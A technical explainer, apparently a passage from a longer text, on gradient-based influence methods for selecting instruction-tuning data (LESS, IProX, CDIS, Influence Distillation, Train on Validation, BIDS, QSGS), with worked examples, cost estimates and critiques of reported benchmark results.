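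The length of the target's own answers also matters. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, computed LESS scores for seven benchmarks. MMLU, which has the shortest answers, received the highest average influence from the pool. Average influence had a correlation of $-0.769$ with answer length across six of the benchmarks, leaving out a test of instruction following that did not fit the pattern. Six points are few for a correlation, though, and across individual target examples it was only $-0.083$. Dai and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens may distort a gradient's direction as well as its norm, and dividing by the norm would not correct the direction. These differences are a problem mainly when a developer compares scores across several target tasks.

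Length is one aspect of an answer's format, and format may explain much of what LESS selects. Xia and colleagues write that their method "goes beyond surface form cues" to find data with the right kind of reasoning. Their main example is a Bengali question from TyDiQA that comes with a passage and asks what year Bengal was divided. Two other methods, one matching words and the other comparing the model's internal representations, chose Bengali examples of unrelated tasks. LESS chose an English question, also with a passage, that asks what year researchers showed that quantum computers were possible. The two questions need the same skill, but their answers also have the same format, a single year.

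Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the two explanations. They rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured text, and compared the gradients of the resulting 35 datasets in eight models. The gradients of datasets with the same format but different benchmarks had a cosine of about 0.4, after a correction for noise in individual gradients. For datasets from the same benchmark with different kinds of format, the cosine was about zero.

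Kim and colleagues also examined the subsets that Xia and colleagues had released. Compared with their share of the pool, letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the subset LESS chose for MMLU, written-out reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the one for BBH, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the one for TyDiQA. These results weaken the claim that LESS recognises reasoning skills, but they don't undermine its measured gains. Kim and colleagues accept that training on data in the target's format often improves benchmark scores. The practical risk arises when the right format and the right content don't occur together in the pool.

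### Compressing the gradients

Storing an Adam update for every example at every checkpoint would take about 290 terabytes, even with only the LoRA weights and two bytes per number. LESS compresses each update to 8,192 numbers by random projection. To compute each of these numbers, it multiplies every one of the update's 135 million entries by a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, and adds up the results. It projects the target's gradients using the same signs.

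The short response and the target from the earlier example, with gradients $(3,4)$ and $(1,0)$, show why dot products roughly survive. Two entries allow four combinations of signs:

| Signs | Sum for $(3,4)$ | Sum for $(1,0)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+,+$ | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| $+,-$ | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| $-,+$ | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| $-,-$ | −7 | −1 | 7 |

The products average 3, which is the dot product of the original vectors. In general, if $s$ is a vector of random signs and $a$ and $b$ are any two gradients,

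$$(s\cdot a)(s\cdot b)=a\cdot b+\sum_{i\neq j}s_i s_j\,a_i b_j.$$

Every term in the last sum is as likely to be positive as negative, so the sum averages to zero. A single set of signs gives a very noisy estimate, but the error of the average over $d$ sets shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. For two unrelated gradients, the error in the cosine is typically about 0.011 with $d = 8{,}192$ and 0.031 with $d = 1{,}024$. The error doesn't depend on the number of weights, which is why such strong compression is possible. The 1984 Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends the guarantee to all pairwise distances in a large set of vectors.

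Xia and colleagues tested four sizes after a warm-up on the full pool. The average score was 48.4 with 1,024 numbers, 48.8 with 2,048, 49.2 with 4,096 and 49.7 with 8,192. They ran each size only once, and each increase is smaller than the variation between runs, but the averages rise steadily, as the theory predicts. Even the smallest size did better than random selection.

The whole procedure is:

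1. Fine-tune the base model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, saving the weights and Adam's averages after each epoch.
2. At each of the four checkpoints, compute the Adam update for every example in the pool, compress it to 8,192 numbers and store it.
3. Compute and compress the gradients of the target examples at the same checkpoints.
4. Calculate the cosine similarities, add them up with the learning-rate weights, and keep the 5% of the pool with the highest scores.

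If the target set covers several subtasks, LESS averages the target gradients within each subtask and gives each pool example its highest score across the subtasks.

### Running cost

Step 2 took 48 hours on a single Nvidia A100 GPU for the pool of 270,679 examples, or about six gradients a second. The stored updates took up 17.7 gigabytes, with 8,192 two-byte numbers for each example at each checkpoint. Comparing them with a target set took less than a minute.

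Computing time and storage grow in proportion to the size of the pool and the number of checkpoints. Using one checkpoint instead of four would cut both by three quarters, but the result was 1.5 points lower in the experiment above.

For a single target task, LESS saves no computation over training on everything. Nikdan and colleagues estimate that computing a gradient for every example takes about as much computation as one epoch of training on the pool. Scoring with four checkpoints is therefore equivalent to four epochs, which is how long Xia and colleagues trained their full-pool models, and LESS also needs the warm-up run and the final fine-tuning. It saves computation on further tasks, each of which needs only the gradients of its few examples, another quick comparison and a short fine-tuning run. A new base model needs its own warm-up run and another 48 hours of scoring, unless the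 developer uses data selected with a different model.

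## Reducing the cost of scoring

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the model, which gives the loss, and a backward pass, which gives the loss's rate of change with respect to each weight. TracInCP needs one gradient per candidate per checkpoint, and each gradient takes more computation in a larger model.

Scoring a pool of 270,000 examples at four checkpoints takes 1.08 million gradients. Nikdan and colleagues count two arithmetic operations per weight per token for a forward pass and four for a backward pass, so a model with seven billion weights needs 42 billion operations per token. If the examples average 200 tokens, one gradient takes 8.4 trillion operations and scoring the whole pool takes about $9\times10^{18}$. The random projections in LESS don't reduce this number, because the program must compute each gradient before it can compress it. A developer can reduce it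 only by computing fewer gradients or by using fewer operations for each one.

### Scoring with a smaller model

A developer can score the pool with a smaller model than the one they plan to fine-tune. Researchers call the smaller model a proxy. Xia and colleagues used the scores of Llama-2-7B to choose data for Llama-2-13B, which is almost twice as large, and for Mistral-7B, which is the same size but comes from a different company. The table gives the average over MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH after fine-tuning on 5% of the pool:

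| Model fine-tuned | Random subset | Subset chosen with Llama-2-7B's scores | Subset chosen with the model's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 51.1 | 54.0 | 53.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.1 | 59.4 | 59.4 |

Scores computed with a proxy model worked as well as the models' own. Xia and colleagues explain that a proxy should work when the dot products between examples' gradients are about the same in both models. In practice, the two models only have to agree on the top of the ranking. Xia and colleagues also found that Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights, could select useful data for much larger Pythia models, although it could not solve the tasks itself.

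Ready-made proxies come in only a few sizes, and nobody knows in advance how closely a small model's gradients match those of a larger model in the same family. To address these drawbacks, Chen and colleagues developed IProX (ICLR 2026), which makes the proxy by compressing the target model, the one the developer will fine-tune.

### Why ordinary compression loses the ranking

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. A common way to compress a matrix $W$ with $n$ rows and $m$ columns is to replace it with a product $AB$, where $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows. This stores $r(n+m)$ numbers instead of $nm$. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, and with $r=500$ the two factors have 4 million. For a given $r$, singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the product with the smallest total squared difference from $W$.

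Chen and colleagues tried this on a small four-layer network. With mild compression the loss stayed close to the original, but the ranking of examples by TracIn score deteriorated much faster. The two-weight model shows how the scores can change while the loss doesn't. Suppose it predicts 0.95 for an example whose right answer is 1, and a compressed copy predicts 1.05. The loss is 0.00125 in both cases, but the error has changed sign, so the gradient points the opposite way and every proponent of that example becomes an opponent.

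SVD treats all differences in the weights as equally bad, whereas their effect depends on the data passing through the matrix. For a single layer, let $h$ be the layer's input on some example and $\delta$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the matrix is then $\delta h^{\top}$, and the layer's contribution to a TracIn score is

$$\big(\delta(z)\cdot\delta(z')\big)\,\big(h(z)\cdot h(z')\big).$$

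If compression changes $W$ by $E$, the loss on the example changes by about $\delta^{\top}E\,h$. The first stage of IProX looks for the compressed matrix $\hat W$ that keeps the average square of this quantity small, which comes to minimising

$$\big\lVert C_\delta^{1/2}\,(W-\hat W)\,C_h^{1/2}\big\rVert_F^2,\qquad C_h=\mathbb{E}[hh^{\top}],\quad C_\delta=\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{\top}].$$

The subscript $F$ means summing the squares of all the matrix's entries. $C_h$ shows which inputs tend to be large, and $C_\delta$ shows which outputs the loss is most sensitive to.

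Suppose $W$ is diagonal with entries 3 and 2, and only one can be kept. SVD keeps the 3. But if the first input is typically 0.1 and the second is typically 1, dropping the 3 changes the layer's output by 0.3, while dropping the 2 changes it by 2. With equal sensitivity to both outputs, IProX multiplies each entry by the size of its input, so it keeps the 2.

Chen and colleagues prove that a small value of this objective limits how much a layer's influence scores can change. The proof makes the strong assumption that the change in the layer's output is never at nearly a right angle to $\delta$. Such a change would barely affect the loss but could alter the gradients, so the assumption excludes one way that loss and influence can diverge.

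### Aligning the gradients

Small errors in each layer add up across a deep network, so IProX has a second stage that trains the compressed model to imitate the target model's gradients. The two sets of gradients have different sizes, because the proxy has $A$ and $B$ where the target has $W$. The chain rule solves this by converting the target's gradient into the proxy's terms:

$$\nabla_A\ell=(\nabla_W\ell)\,B^{\top},\qquad \nabla_B\ell=A^{\top}(\nabla_W\ell).$$

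Training raises the cosine similarity between the proxy's gradients and these converted ones. A second term in the training loss keeps the proxy's output probabilities close to the target model's. Both stages together use 1% of the pool. The main experiment uses Dolly, a pool of 15,011 pairs, so this is about 15 pairs for the input and gradient statistics and 135 for the alignment.

### What IProX achieved

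Chen and colleagues tested four target models with three to seven billion weights. They warmed up each one on a random 5% of Dolly, scored the pool by cosine similarity, and fine-tuned the target model on the top 5%, about 750 examples. The table gives the average score on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA, with the number of weights in the scoring model in brackets:

| Target model | Its own scores | Ready-made proxy | Smallest IProX proxy | Largest IProX proxy |
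|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1B) | 47.54 (1.3B) | 48.97 (2.5B) |
| Gemma3-4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1B) | 45.65 (1.6B) | 47.06 (3B) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7B) | 64.18 (1.5B) | 65.32 (3.1B) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5B) | 60.43 (3.3B) | 61.62 (5.8B) |

Every IProX proxy beat the ready-made one, but only the 1.5B proxy for Qwen3 did so with fewer weights, and its lead was 0.4 points. The comparisons also lack any measure of spread between runs. They have no random baseline either, so the table doesn't show how much any scoring model improves on choosing randomly from Dolly. Nearly all the differences come from BBH and TyDiQA. MMLU scores for any one target model varied by less than a point.

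On one Nvidia GH200 chip, scoring the pool with the target model, Llama3.2-3B, took about 90 minutes. Scoring with IProX took 38 to 44 minutes, plus about 2 for compression and 3 to 5 for alignment, or 43 to 51 in total. The ready-made 1B model took about 40. IProX takes roughly half as long as the target model but is no faster than the 1B model, so a developer would choose it over the 1B model because it selects a better subset.

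In IProX, the weighted compression matters more than the alignment stage. With the 2.5B proxy for Llama3.2-3B, replacing the weighted compression with ordinary SVD while keeping the alignment lowered the average from 48.97 to 46.63, below that of the ready-made proxy. Keeping the weighting and skipping the alignment gave 48.1. Alignment helped more at stronger compression. The size of the proxy can only be reduced so far, because IProX leaves the embeddings and the output layer uncompressed and model quality drops sharply once the rank falls below about a tenth of the original.

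### Whether a more exact score gives a better subset

Data chosen with the target model's own scores worked better than data chosen with the proxy for only one of the four models, even though Chen and colleagues designed the proxy to reproduce those scores. On Qwen3-4B, the data chosen with the 3.1B proxy gave an average of 65.3, compared with 64.7 for the data chosen with the model's own scores. Llama-2-13B also did better with data chosen using the smaller model.

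Chance could explain some of these leads. The leads on Qwen3-4B and Qwen2-7B are 0.6 and 0.4 points, and two runs of the same LESS configuration have differed by 0.8. Chance is a less likely explanation for Gemma3-4B, where the lead is 1.9 points and all three IProX proxies beat the model's own scores. Most of that lead comes from TyDiQA, for which the target set has nine examples.

Chen and colleagues suggest that compression blurs the less important gradient directions and so lets more varied examples into the subset. They found that examples in the IProX subsets lay further from their nearest neighbours than examples chosen with the 1B model. But testing the explanation requires the same measurement for the subset chosen with the 3B model's own scores, which they did not report.

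A simpler explanation is that the target model's score is also an approximation. It uses a linear approximation of the loss, relies on very few checkpoints, and ignores overlap between examples. A proxy that matches it perfectly reproduces these errors. Accuracy still matters up to a point, as the failure of ordinary SVD shows, and on Llama3.2-3B the results improved steadily with the size of the proxy. Beyond that point, closer agreement with the target model's score seems to help little. A high correlation with that score is therefore weak evidence that an approximate method selects good data, and fine-tuning on the subset it picks is a better test.

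### Reusing old gradients

With a proxy, each gradient takes less computation. Su and colleagues instead compute fewer gradients by reusing the pool's gradients from an earlier checkpoint. The target set is small, so they recompute its gradients at every checkpoint. The warm-up experiments showed that the old gradients preserve most of the ranking but miss some of the examples that should rank highest.

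CDIS scores the whole pool with the old gradients, recomputes the gradients of the 30% that score highest, and replaces their scores with exact ones. It then fits a straight line from old scores to new ones on those examples and uses it to adjust the remaining scores.

Recomputing only some of the scores can be enough. Suppose the lowest score in the true top tenth is 0.50 and no adjusted old score is wrong by more than 0.05. An example with an adjusted score below 0.45 cannot have a true score of 0.50 or higher, so the program can safely skip it. The developer doesn't know either number beforehand, so Su and colleagues recompute scores for the fraction they want to select plus a margin of 20% of the pool.

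The method computes every example's gradient at the first checkpoint and recomputes only a selected 30% at each later one. In all seven settings tested, which covered two models, two pools and two target tasks, this recovered the exact top tenth of examples. Recomputing a random 30% recovered only 89% to 92% of it. With four checkpoints, the method computes 1.9 gradients per example instead of 4, or 513,000 instead of 1.08 million for the pool of 270,000. For a pool of 10,000 and a model with four billion weights, each later checkpoint took 1,087 seconds instead of 3,936. The first checkpoint saves no time because it still requires every gradient.

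Old gradients are less reliable if they come from early in training, when gradients change quickly. Gradients from step 40 recovered only 57% to 77% of the top tenth at step 120. The recomputed examples have both an old and a new score, so a low correlation between the two can serve as a warning. The correlation was below 0.65 in the four cases where the method recovered less than 95% of the right examples.

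Partly recomputed scores did less well in the fine-tuning test. Su and colleagues selected 1,000 examples for GSM8K, half from a pool of mathematics problems and half from Dolly pairs. The fine-tuned models solved 55.3% of the test problems with exact scores, 51.0% with partly recomputed scores and 38.9% with random examples. Retraining on an identical subset gave results with a standard deviation of 4.25 points, so the 4.3-point loss could be noise. But partly recomputed scores gave lower accuracy in every retraining comparison, by an average of 4.9 points for one pair of subsets and 7.5 for the other.

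The approximate subsets shared 86% to 94% of their examples with the exact ones. Most of the recomputed examples were mathematics problems, which score highest for this target, so the choice among the Dolly pairs relied on old scores. Recomputing the top 30% within each group of examples recovered at least 99% of the exact subset for this task. Su and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the subset selected this way.

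### Scoring a few landmarks

Influence Distillation, the method of Nikdan and colleagues, computes exact gradients for only a small random part of the pool, called landmarks, and estimates the other examples' scores. It gives every example an embedding, a vector that takes much less compute than a gradient. It then writes each embedding as a weighted sum of the landmarks' embeddings and applies the same weights to the landmarks' scores. If an example's embedding is 0.7 times one landmark's plus 0.3 times another's, and those landmarks score 0.5 and $-0.1$, the example's estimated score is $0.7\times0.5+0.3\times(-0.1)=0.32$.

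This assumes that relationships between embeddings also hold between gradients, but with ordinary text embeddings they hold only weakly. Nikdan and colleagues therefore use the rate at which the output of the model's first four layers changes when those layers' weights move in a random direction. This rate carries some information about how the example interacts with the weights, and computing it takes only a few layers and no backward pass.

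Their main experiments selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 using 4,096 landmarks. By their count, which leaves out the length of the examples and the warm-up run, scoring for Llama-2-7B took 872 trillion operations, about 700 trillion for the embeddings and 172 trillion for the landmarks. Counted the same way, computing an exact gradient for every example at one checkpoint would take 8,400 trillion. The "up to 3.5 times faster" in their summary is relative to RDS+, which compares the model's internal representations and needs one full forward pass per example.

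Over six benchmarks and three random seeds, the selected subsets beat random ones by an average of 2.3 points on Llama-2-7B, 0.8 on Llama-3.2-3B, 6.5 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.2 on Qwen2.5-3B. The 6.5-point gain comes almost entirely from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, where the score rose from 16.5 to 54.4 with a standard deviation of 13. On the other five benchmarks, the same model gained 0.2 points on average. RDS+ did better on Llama-3.2-3B and worse on the other three models.

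Nikdan and colleagues also checked how much accuracy the shortcut loses. When they used the true gradients as embeddings, the reconstructed gradients had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the real ones, which makes the selection nearly the same as with exact gradients. The resulting models were about as good as those from the low-compute embeddings, scoring 43.7 against 43.2 on BBH and 84.5 against 83.2 on SQuAD, though the true-gradient version was run only once. This fits with the IProX experiments, in which better scores stopped producing clearly better models.

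### Training on the target set

The dot product of two gradients is the same in either order. To first order, a step on a pool example $z$ therefore lowers the loss on a target example by as much as a step on the target example lowers the loss on $z$. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, use this symmetry to avoid per-example gradients. Write $w_z$ for the weights after one step on $z$, and $w_{\text{target}}$ for the weights after one step on the average loss over the whole target set. Then

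$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[\ell(w,z'_m)-\ell(w_z,z'_m)\big]\approx\ell(w,z)-\ell(w_{\text{target}},z).$$

Computing the left side takes a separate step for every candidate, while computing the right side takes a single step on the target set and two measurements of the loss on each candidate, before and after that step.

In the two-weight model at the starting weights $(0,0)$, a step on the target moves the weights to $(0.1,0.1)$ and lowers the loss on A from 0.5 to 0.405. A step on A lowers the target's loss by the same amount, 0.095. Swapping the roles is less accurate for D, whose right answer is 5. A step on the target lowers the loss on D by 0.495, while a step on D lowers the target's loss by only 0.375. The first-order estimate is 0.5 in both cases.

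The full method trains a model on a random part of the pool for an epoch, then trains a copy of it on the target set for an epoch at a tenth of the learning rate. It scores each remaining candidate by how much its loss differs between the model and the copy. It repeats this after each epoch and averages the results. Short responses again tend to get extreme scores, so Jain and colleagues divide the candidates into ten groups by length and select equally from each.

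They tested the method on Llama-3-8B with a pool of 36,864 examples and a target set of 1,024. In most of the five experiments, which mixed three instruction datasets in different ways, the models had a lower test loss than those trained on random data or on data selected with LESS. LESS did slightly better in one experiment, where the pool contained no data from the target's source. Each result is an average over ten runs, more than most selection studies use. But they measured loss, not the accuracy of the answers, and half of each selected subset consisted of random examples, which they added for variety. The target set was also more than twice as large as any that Nikdan and colleagues used, which had between 8 and 500 examples.

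By the operation count used for the 270,000-example pool, two forward passes take four operations per weight and token and a gradient takes six, so Train on Validation saves only a third of the arithmetic. It also avoids storing gradients, and a GPU can measure the losses of many examples at once. LESS still has an advantage for a developer with many target tasks, because it can reuse its stored gradients, while Train on Validation must run the whole pool through the model again for each task.

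## Turning scores into a top-K subset

Whichever method a developer uses, scoring produces a table with a row for every candidate in the pool and a column for every target example. With the 270,679 candidates in the *LESS* pool and the 285 target examples for MMLU, the table has about 77 million scores. The developer then needs a rule for choosing $K$ rows, and two rules can keep quite different examples from the same table.

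### Mean, maximum and round-robin

The simplest rule averages each row and keeps the $K$ candidates with the highest averages. If the benefits of examples were additive, this would be the best rule for lowering the average loss over the target set. Summing each row gives the same ranking, so papers describe the rule either way.

LESS instead uses a candidate's highest score in any column as its overall score. Each task in the target set has one column, so MMLU has 57 columns for its subjects and TyDiQA has nine for its languages. Xia and colleagues wanted an example to qualify even if it helped with only one task.

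Round-robin selection cycles through the target examples. For each one, it adds the remaining candidate with the highest score in that example's column, and it stops when the subset has $K$ members.

Suppose the pool has four candidates, the target set has one example of each of two tasks, and $K=2$:

| Candidate | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
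| c2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| c3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| c4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.6 |

The mean keeps c3 and c1. The maximum keeps c1 and c2, which leaves the subset with nothing for task 2. Round-robin keeps c1 and c4, the best candidate for each task.

The mean and the maximum both compare scores across columns, so a task with higher scores can take most of the budget. This may be one reason the maximum often did worse than round-robin in the 2026 comparison by Nayak and colleagues. Rank and vote aggregation, which Vitel and Chhabra used to remove mislabelled examples, avoid a similar problem by ignoring the size of the scores. Round-robin gives every target example an equal share of the budget, even if the pool contains nothing useful for it. If c3 scored 0 on task 2 and c4 scored 0.01, c4 would still get a place.

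### Optimal transport

Optimal transport compares the subset with the target set as a whole. It starts with weight spread equally over the target examples and moves it until it is spread equally over the selected examples. Each unit of weight moved adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the two examples' gradients. The transport distance is the smallest possible total penalty, and the rule keeps the $K$ candidates that together have the lowest transport distance.

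In the table, the distance between a candidate and a task is 1 minus the score. For c1 and c4, half the sand moves a distance of 0.1 and the other half moves 0.4, so the average distance is 0.25. The average is 0.30 for c1 and c3. It is 0.55 for c1 and c2, because the sand from task 2 moves a distance of 1 to a candidate that scores 0 on that task. The best pair is therefore c1 and c4, the same pair that round-robin selection picks.

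In *TAROT*, Feng, Nie and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging influence over the target examples works when those examples are alike but fails when they form several groups. They plotted the gradients of street scenes selected for an image task. The scenes chosen by average influence clustered around the centre of the target set, while those chosen by optimal transport were spread across it.

There are too many subsets to check them all, so the method adds the nearest candidate to each target example, then the second nearest, and so on. It solves a transport problem only to choose among the last few candidates when they don't all fit. This is close to round-robin selection. The main difference is that Feng and colleagues rescale the gradients before computing distances, so that a few directions don't dominate.

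Nayak and colleagues tested three other transport rules. In KNN-Uniform, each target example divides its weight evenly among its nearest candidates, and the rule selects the candidates with the most total weight. KNN-KDE gives less weight to candidates in crowded regions, so near-duplicates no longer each receive a full share. Their own rule, unbalanced optimal transport, can leave some weight unmoved in exchange for a penalty, so an unusual target example doesn't have to be matched to a poor candidate.

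### Counting the same benefit twice

Now suppose that c1 and c2 are near copies, such as the same mathematics problem with different names. Let the loss on each task start at 1, and let an example's score be the fraction of the remaining loss that it removes. Training on c1 lowers the loss on task 1 from 1 to 0.1, so c1 scores 0.9. Training on c2 then removes 0.08 of the remaining 0.1, so c2 scores 0.8. Together they lower the loss by 0.98, but their scores add up to 1.7, which is more than the entire starting loss.

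The sum is inaccurate because each score is calculated as if the other example were absent. Xia and colleagues list this as a limitation of LESS, but judge that more sophisticated methods that account for such interactions require too much computation for language models.

The table of scores doesn't show whether two candidates are near-copies of each other. If the scores are cosine similarities, and candidates c1 and c2 score 0.9 and 0.8 against the same target gradient, the cosine between their gradients could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. Detecting near-copies therefore requires comparing the candidates directly.

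The highest-scoring examples are often redundant. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that the most influential examples often form clusters. It also warns that rewarding diversity can favour outliers, since an example unlike all the others always counts as diverse.

### BIDS: balancing the skills

Dai and colleagues designed BIDS (Balanced and Influential Data Selection) for target sets that cover several skills, after seeing the maximum rule fail. When they applied the rule to LESS scores for seven benchmarks, the selected examples most often scored highest on MMLU. Yet the resulting models were frequently no better on MMLU than models trained on random data, and they were 2 to 3 points worse on BBH.

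BIDS first puts the columns on the same scale. If $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of column $j$, each score becomes

$$\tilde A_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

It then builds the subset $S$ one example at a time. Each step adds the candidate with the largest value of

$$\Delta_i=\max_j\Big(\tilde A_{ij}-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\tilde A_{kj}\Big),$$

which is the candidate's biggest advantage, on any target example, over the average of the examples already in the subset. A skill that the subset neglects has a low average, so candidates that help with it gain an advantage.

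In the four-candidate table, the normalised scores are $(0.87,-0.86)$ for c1, $(0.62,-0.86)$ for c2, $(-0.12,0.70)$ for c3 and $(-1.36,1.02)$ for c4. If we take the average of the empty subset as zero, BIDS picks c4 first. The average for task 1 is then $-1.36$, so c1 has an advantage of 2.23 and comes second. If $K$ is 3, BIDS picks c2 next, because its advantage is 0.87 and c3's is 0.62. BIDS balances the tasks but never compares candidates with each other, so it can still select a near copy of one it has already picked.

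The experiments used UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Dai and colleagues took 50 target examples from each of seven benchmarks, 350 in all, and fine-tuned two models for two epochs on 5%, 10% and 15% of the pool. The table gives the average score over the seven benchmarks:

| Selection rule | Llama-3-8B, 5% | 10% | 15% | Mistral-7B, 5% | 10% | 15% |
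|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| Sum over target examples | 44.2 | 44.6 | 44.9 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| Maximum over tasks (LESS) | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 41.8 |
| Maximum over target examples | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 42.0 |
| The same, after normalising | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 41.0 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 |

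BIDS ranked first or tied for first in every column, and both normalising and step-by-step selection contributed. Its gains over random selection are small, though, ranging from 0.4 to 1.5 points, and the random figure is an average of only two draws.

Much of the gain also comes from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. On Llama-3-8B with 15% of the pool, BIDS scored 22.6 on IFEval and random selection scored 18.8. On the other six benchmarks, BIDS averaged 0.2 points below random selection at 15%, but 0.8 points above it at 5% and 0.4 points above it at 10%. IFEval scores vary so much that Dai and colleagues reported the median of three runs for that benchmark.

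The 15% subset chosen by BIDS averaged 47.1 after four epochs of training, slightly above the full pool's 46.9 after one epoch and 46.7 after four. The differences on individual skills were much larger. After four epochs, the full pool scored higher than the BIDS subset on the MATH benchmark (32.3 against 26.9) but lower on IFEval (17.9 against 23.4), so a developer who cared mostly about mathematics would prefer the full pool. Selection didn't save computation here either, because Dai and colleagues warmed up the scoring model on the entire pool for four epochs.

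When they added normalisation and then step-by-step selection, the highest average influence on any target example fell, but the models got better. The subsets with the largest scores were therefore not the most useful, which fits the idea that their examples' apparent benefits partly overlapped.

### Penalising similarity

A direct way to avoid near copies is to compare each candidate with the examples already chosen. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* uses a filter that goes down the ranking and skips any candidate whose text embedding has a cosine similarity above a fixed threshold with an example already in the subset. If the threshold is 0.95, c1 is in the subset, and the embeddings of c1 and c2 have a similarity of 0.98, the filter skips c2 even if its score is high.

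Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, use a penalty instead of a cut-off. Their method, QSGS, gives each subset the value

$$f(S)=\sum_{z\in S}\text{Rel}(z)-\lambda\sum_{\substack{z,u\in S\\ z\neq u}}\text{sim}(z,u).$$

Here $\text{Rel}(z)$ is the sum of the candidate's LESS-style scores over all target examples, and $\text{sim}(z,u)$ is the sum over checkpoints, weighted by learning rate, of 1 plus the cosine between the two candidates' compressed gradients. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The function is submodular, so the gain from adding a given example never increases as the subset grows.

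The algorithm starts with an empty subset and repeatedly adds the candidate with the largest gain,

$$\text{Rel}(z)-2\lambda\sum_{u\in S}\text{sim}(z,u).$$

The factor of 2 appears because the double sum counts every pair twice. This greedy procedure is not guaranteed to come close to the best subset. Such guarantees exist for randomised algorithms, but Zhao and colleagues chose the greedy one because it is simple and fast.

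For the four candidates, suppose the two target gradients are at right angles and the candidates have nothing else in common, except that c1 and c2 are as similar as their scores allow. The cosines are then 0.98 for c1 and c2, 0.45 for c1 and c3, 0.40 for c2 and c3, 0.30 for c3 and c4, and zero for the other pairs. The constant 1 in the similarity affects all remaining candidates equally, so we can ignore it. With $\lambda=0.2$, the algorithm picks c3 first, because its relevance is 1.0, and c1 second. It picks c4 third, with a gain of $0.6-0.4\times0.30=0.48$. Although c2 has higher relevance, it is nearly a copy of c1, so its gain is only $0.8-0.4\times(0.40+0.98)=0.25$.

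The next table shows the subset each rule selects and, in brackets, the total fall in loss over the two tasks. The fall again assumes that each example removes a fixed fraction of the remaining loss.

| Rule | $K=2$ | $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | c1, c3 (1.45) | c1, c2, c3 (1.49) |
| Maximum | c1, c2 (0.98) | c1, c2, c4 (1.58) |
| Round-robin | c1, c4 (1.50) | c1, c2, c4 (1.58) |
| BIDS | c1, c4 (1.50) | c1, c2, c4 (1.58) |
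| Exact optimal transport | c1, c4 (1.50) | c1, c3, c4 (1.75) |
| Similarity penalty | c1, c3 (1.45) | c1, c3, c4 (1.75) |

Exact transport also leaves out c2, but because of how the sand must be divided rather than because c2 is a copy. Each of the three selected examples must receive a third of the sand, so if c2 were selected, some of the sand from task 2 would have to go to it.

Zhao and colleagues tested QSGS on the same pool and benchmarks as LESS, with three models and three random seeds. Most of their experiments kept only 0.5% of the pool, or about 1,350 examples. QSGS beat LESS in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.6 points on average. The largest average lead was 2.2 points on Llama-2-7B and the smallest 0.9 on Llama-3-8B. The MMLU scores for Llama-2-7B show how the lead depended on the budget:

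| Share of the pool | Random | LESS | QSGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| 1% | 45.9 | 46.3 | 48.5 |
| 0.5% | 45.0 | 45.2 | 47.9 |

Zhao and colleagues explain that a redundant example wastes a larger share of a small budget. QSGS also uses the warm-up model to generate examples modelled on the target set and adds up to ten of them to the subset, so not all of its lead comes from the penalty. The penalty does account for most of the gain, since replacing top-$K$ selection with it raised the MMLU score from 45.9 to 47.4 with the same gradients and no generated examples.

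They also report that Mistral-7B matched the full pool's scores with only 0.5% of the data. This is less impressive because random data came close too. The full-pool scores are the same as those of Xia and colleagues, whose random 5% of the pool scored 60.0 on MMLU and 54.5 on BBH, compared with 60.4 and 53.2 for QSGS.

The form of the penalty mattered more than its strength. MMLU scores varied by only 1.1 points as $\lambda$ changed by a factor of 50, with the best results at small values. An alternative, facility location, did worse than ordinary top-$K$ selection. It scores each target example only by its most similar selected example, so after c1 and c4, neither c2 nor c3 would add anything. On MMLU, no candidate added anything after about ten selections, so the remaining choices were effectively random.

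Comparing candidates with uncompressed gradients lowered the score to 45.1, below every compressed version, and the cause is unclear. Zhao and colleagues suggest that cosines between very long vectors are close to zero, which removes the penalty, and that random projection makes similar examples look similar again. But random projection preserves cosines on average and only adds noise, so it can't restore a similarity that the full gradients lack.

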